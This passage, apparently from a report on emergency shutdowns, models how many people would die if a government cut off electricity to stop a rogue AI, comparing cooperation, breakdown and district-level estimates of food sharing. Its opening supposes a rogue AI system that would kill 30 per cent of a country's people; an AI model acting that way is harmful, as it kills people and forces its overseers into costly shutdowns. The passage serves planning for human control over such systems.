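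But a pessimistic estimate is not always the cautious choice. Suppose a rogue AI system will kill 30 per cent of a country's people unless the government cuts off the electricity, and the country has plenty of food. Under the cooperation estimate, the shutdown would kill 5 per cent, so the government should order it. Under the breakdown estimate, it would kill 40 per cent, so the government should not. If people would cooperate, a government that relied on the pessimistic estimate would let an additional quarter of the population die. Gruetzemacher makes a related point about preparation, that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable.

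The remaining option, which fits the history best, is to let behaviour depend on time, food and armed groups. People shared widely in the first days of most disasters, hid food as hunger deepened, and lost control of roads mainly where gangs or militias already existed. An estimator might therefore start with a high *e* everywhere and lower it as food stocks run down, sooner in places that already have armed groups.

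Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people live where the police still work and stocks remain, with *e* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1 per cent. Another 30 per cent live where families have begun to hide food, with *e* at 0.7 and *v* at 1 per cent. The last 10 per cent live where armed groups hold the roads, with *e* at 0.5 and *v* at 5 per cent. If *f* is 1.2 in every district, deaths are 5, 16 and 40 per cent in the three groups, or about 12 per cent nationally.

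If we use a single national average, *e* is 0.8, which looks like enough to feed everyone, and the model puts deaths at only about 6 per cent. This misses half the deaths because it treats spare food in the calm districts as if it were already in the hungry ones. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same objection to giving AI safeguards one overall score, because improvements in some places can hide a serious weakness in another.

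A conditional estimate needs many numbers that nobody has measured. An estimator could adjust them until the total seemed right, and the detail would make the guess look like a finding. It would help to publish every input and to run the same calculation with cooperation everywhere and then with breakdown everywhere, so that readers could see how much the middle figure depended on judgement.

District-level detail also matters less in a severe shortage. If *f* is 0.6 everywhere in the same country, calculating from the national average or district by district gives 52 per cent deaths either way, because even the calm districts have no spare food to distort the average. An estimator with limited time would then do better to find out how long repairs would take.
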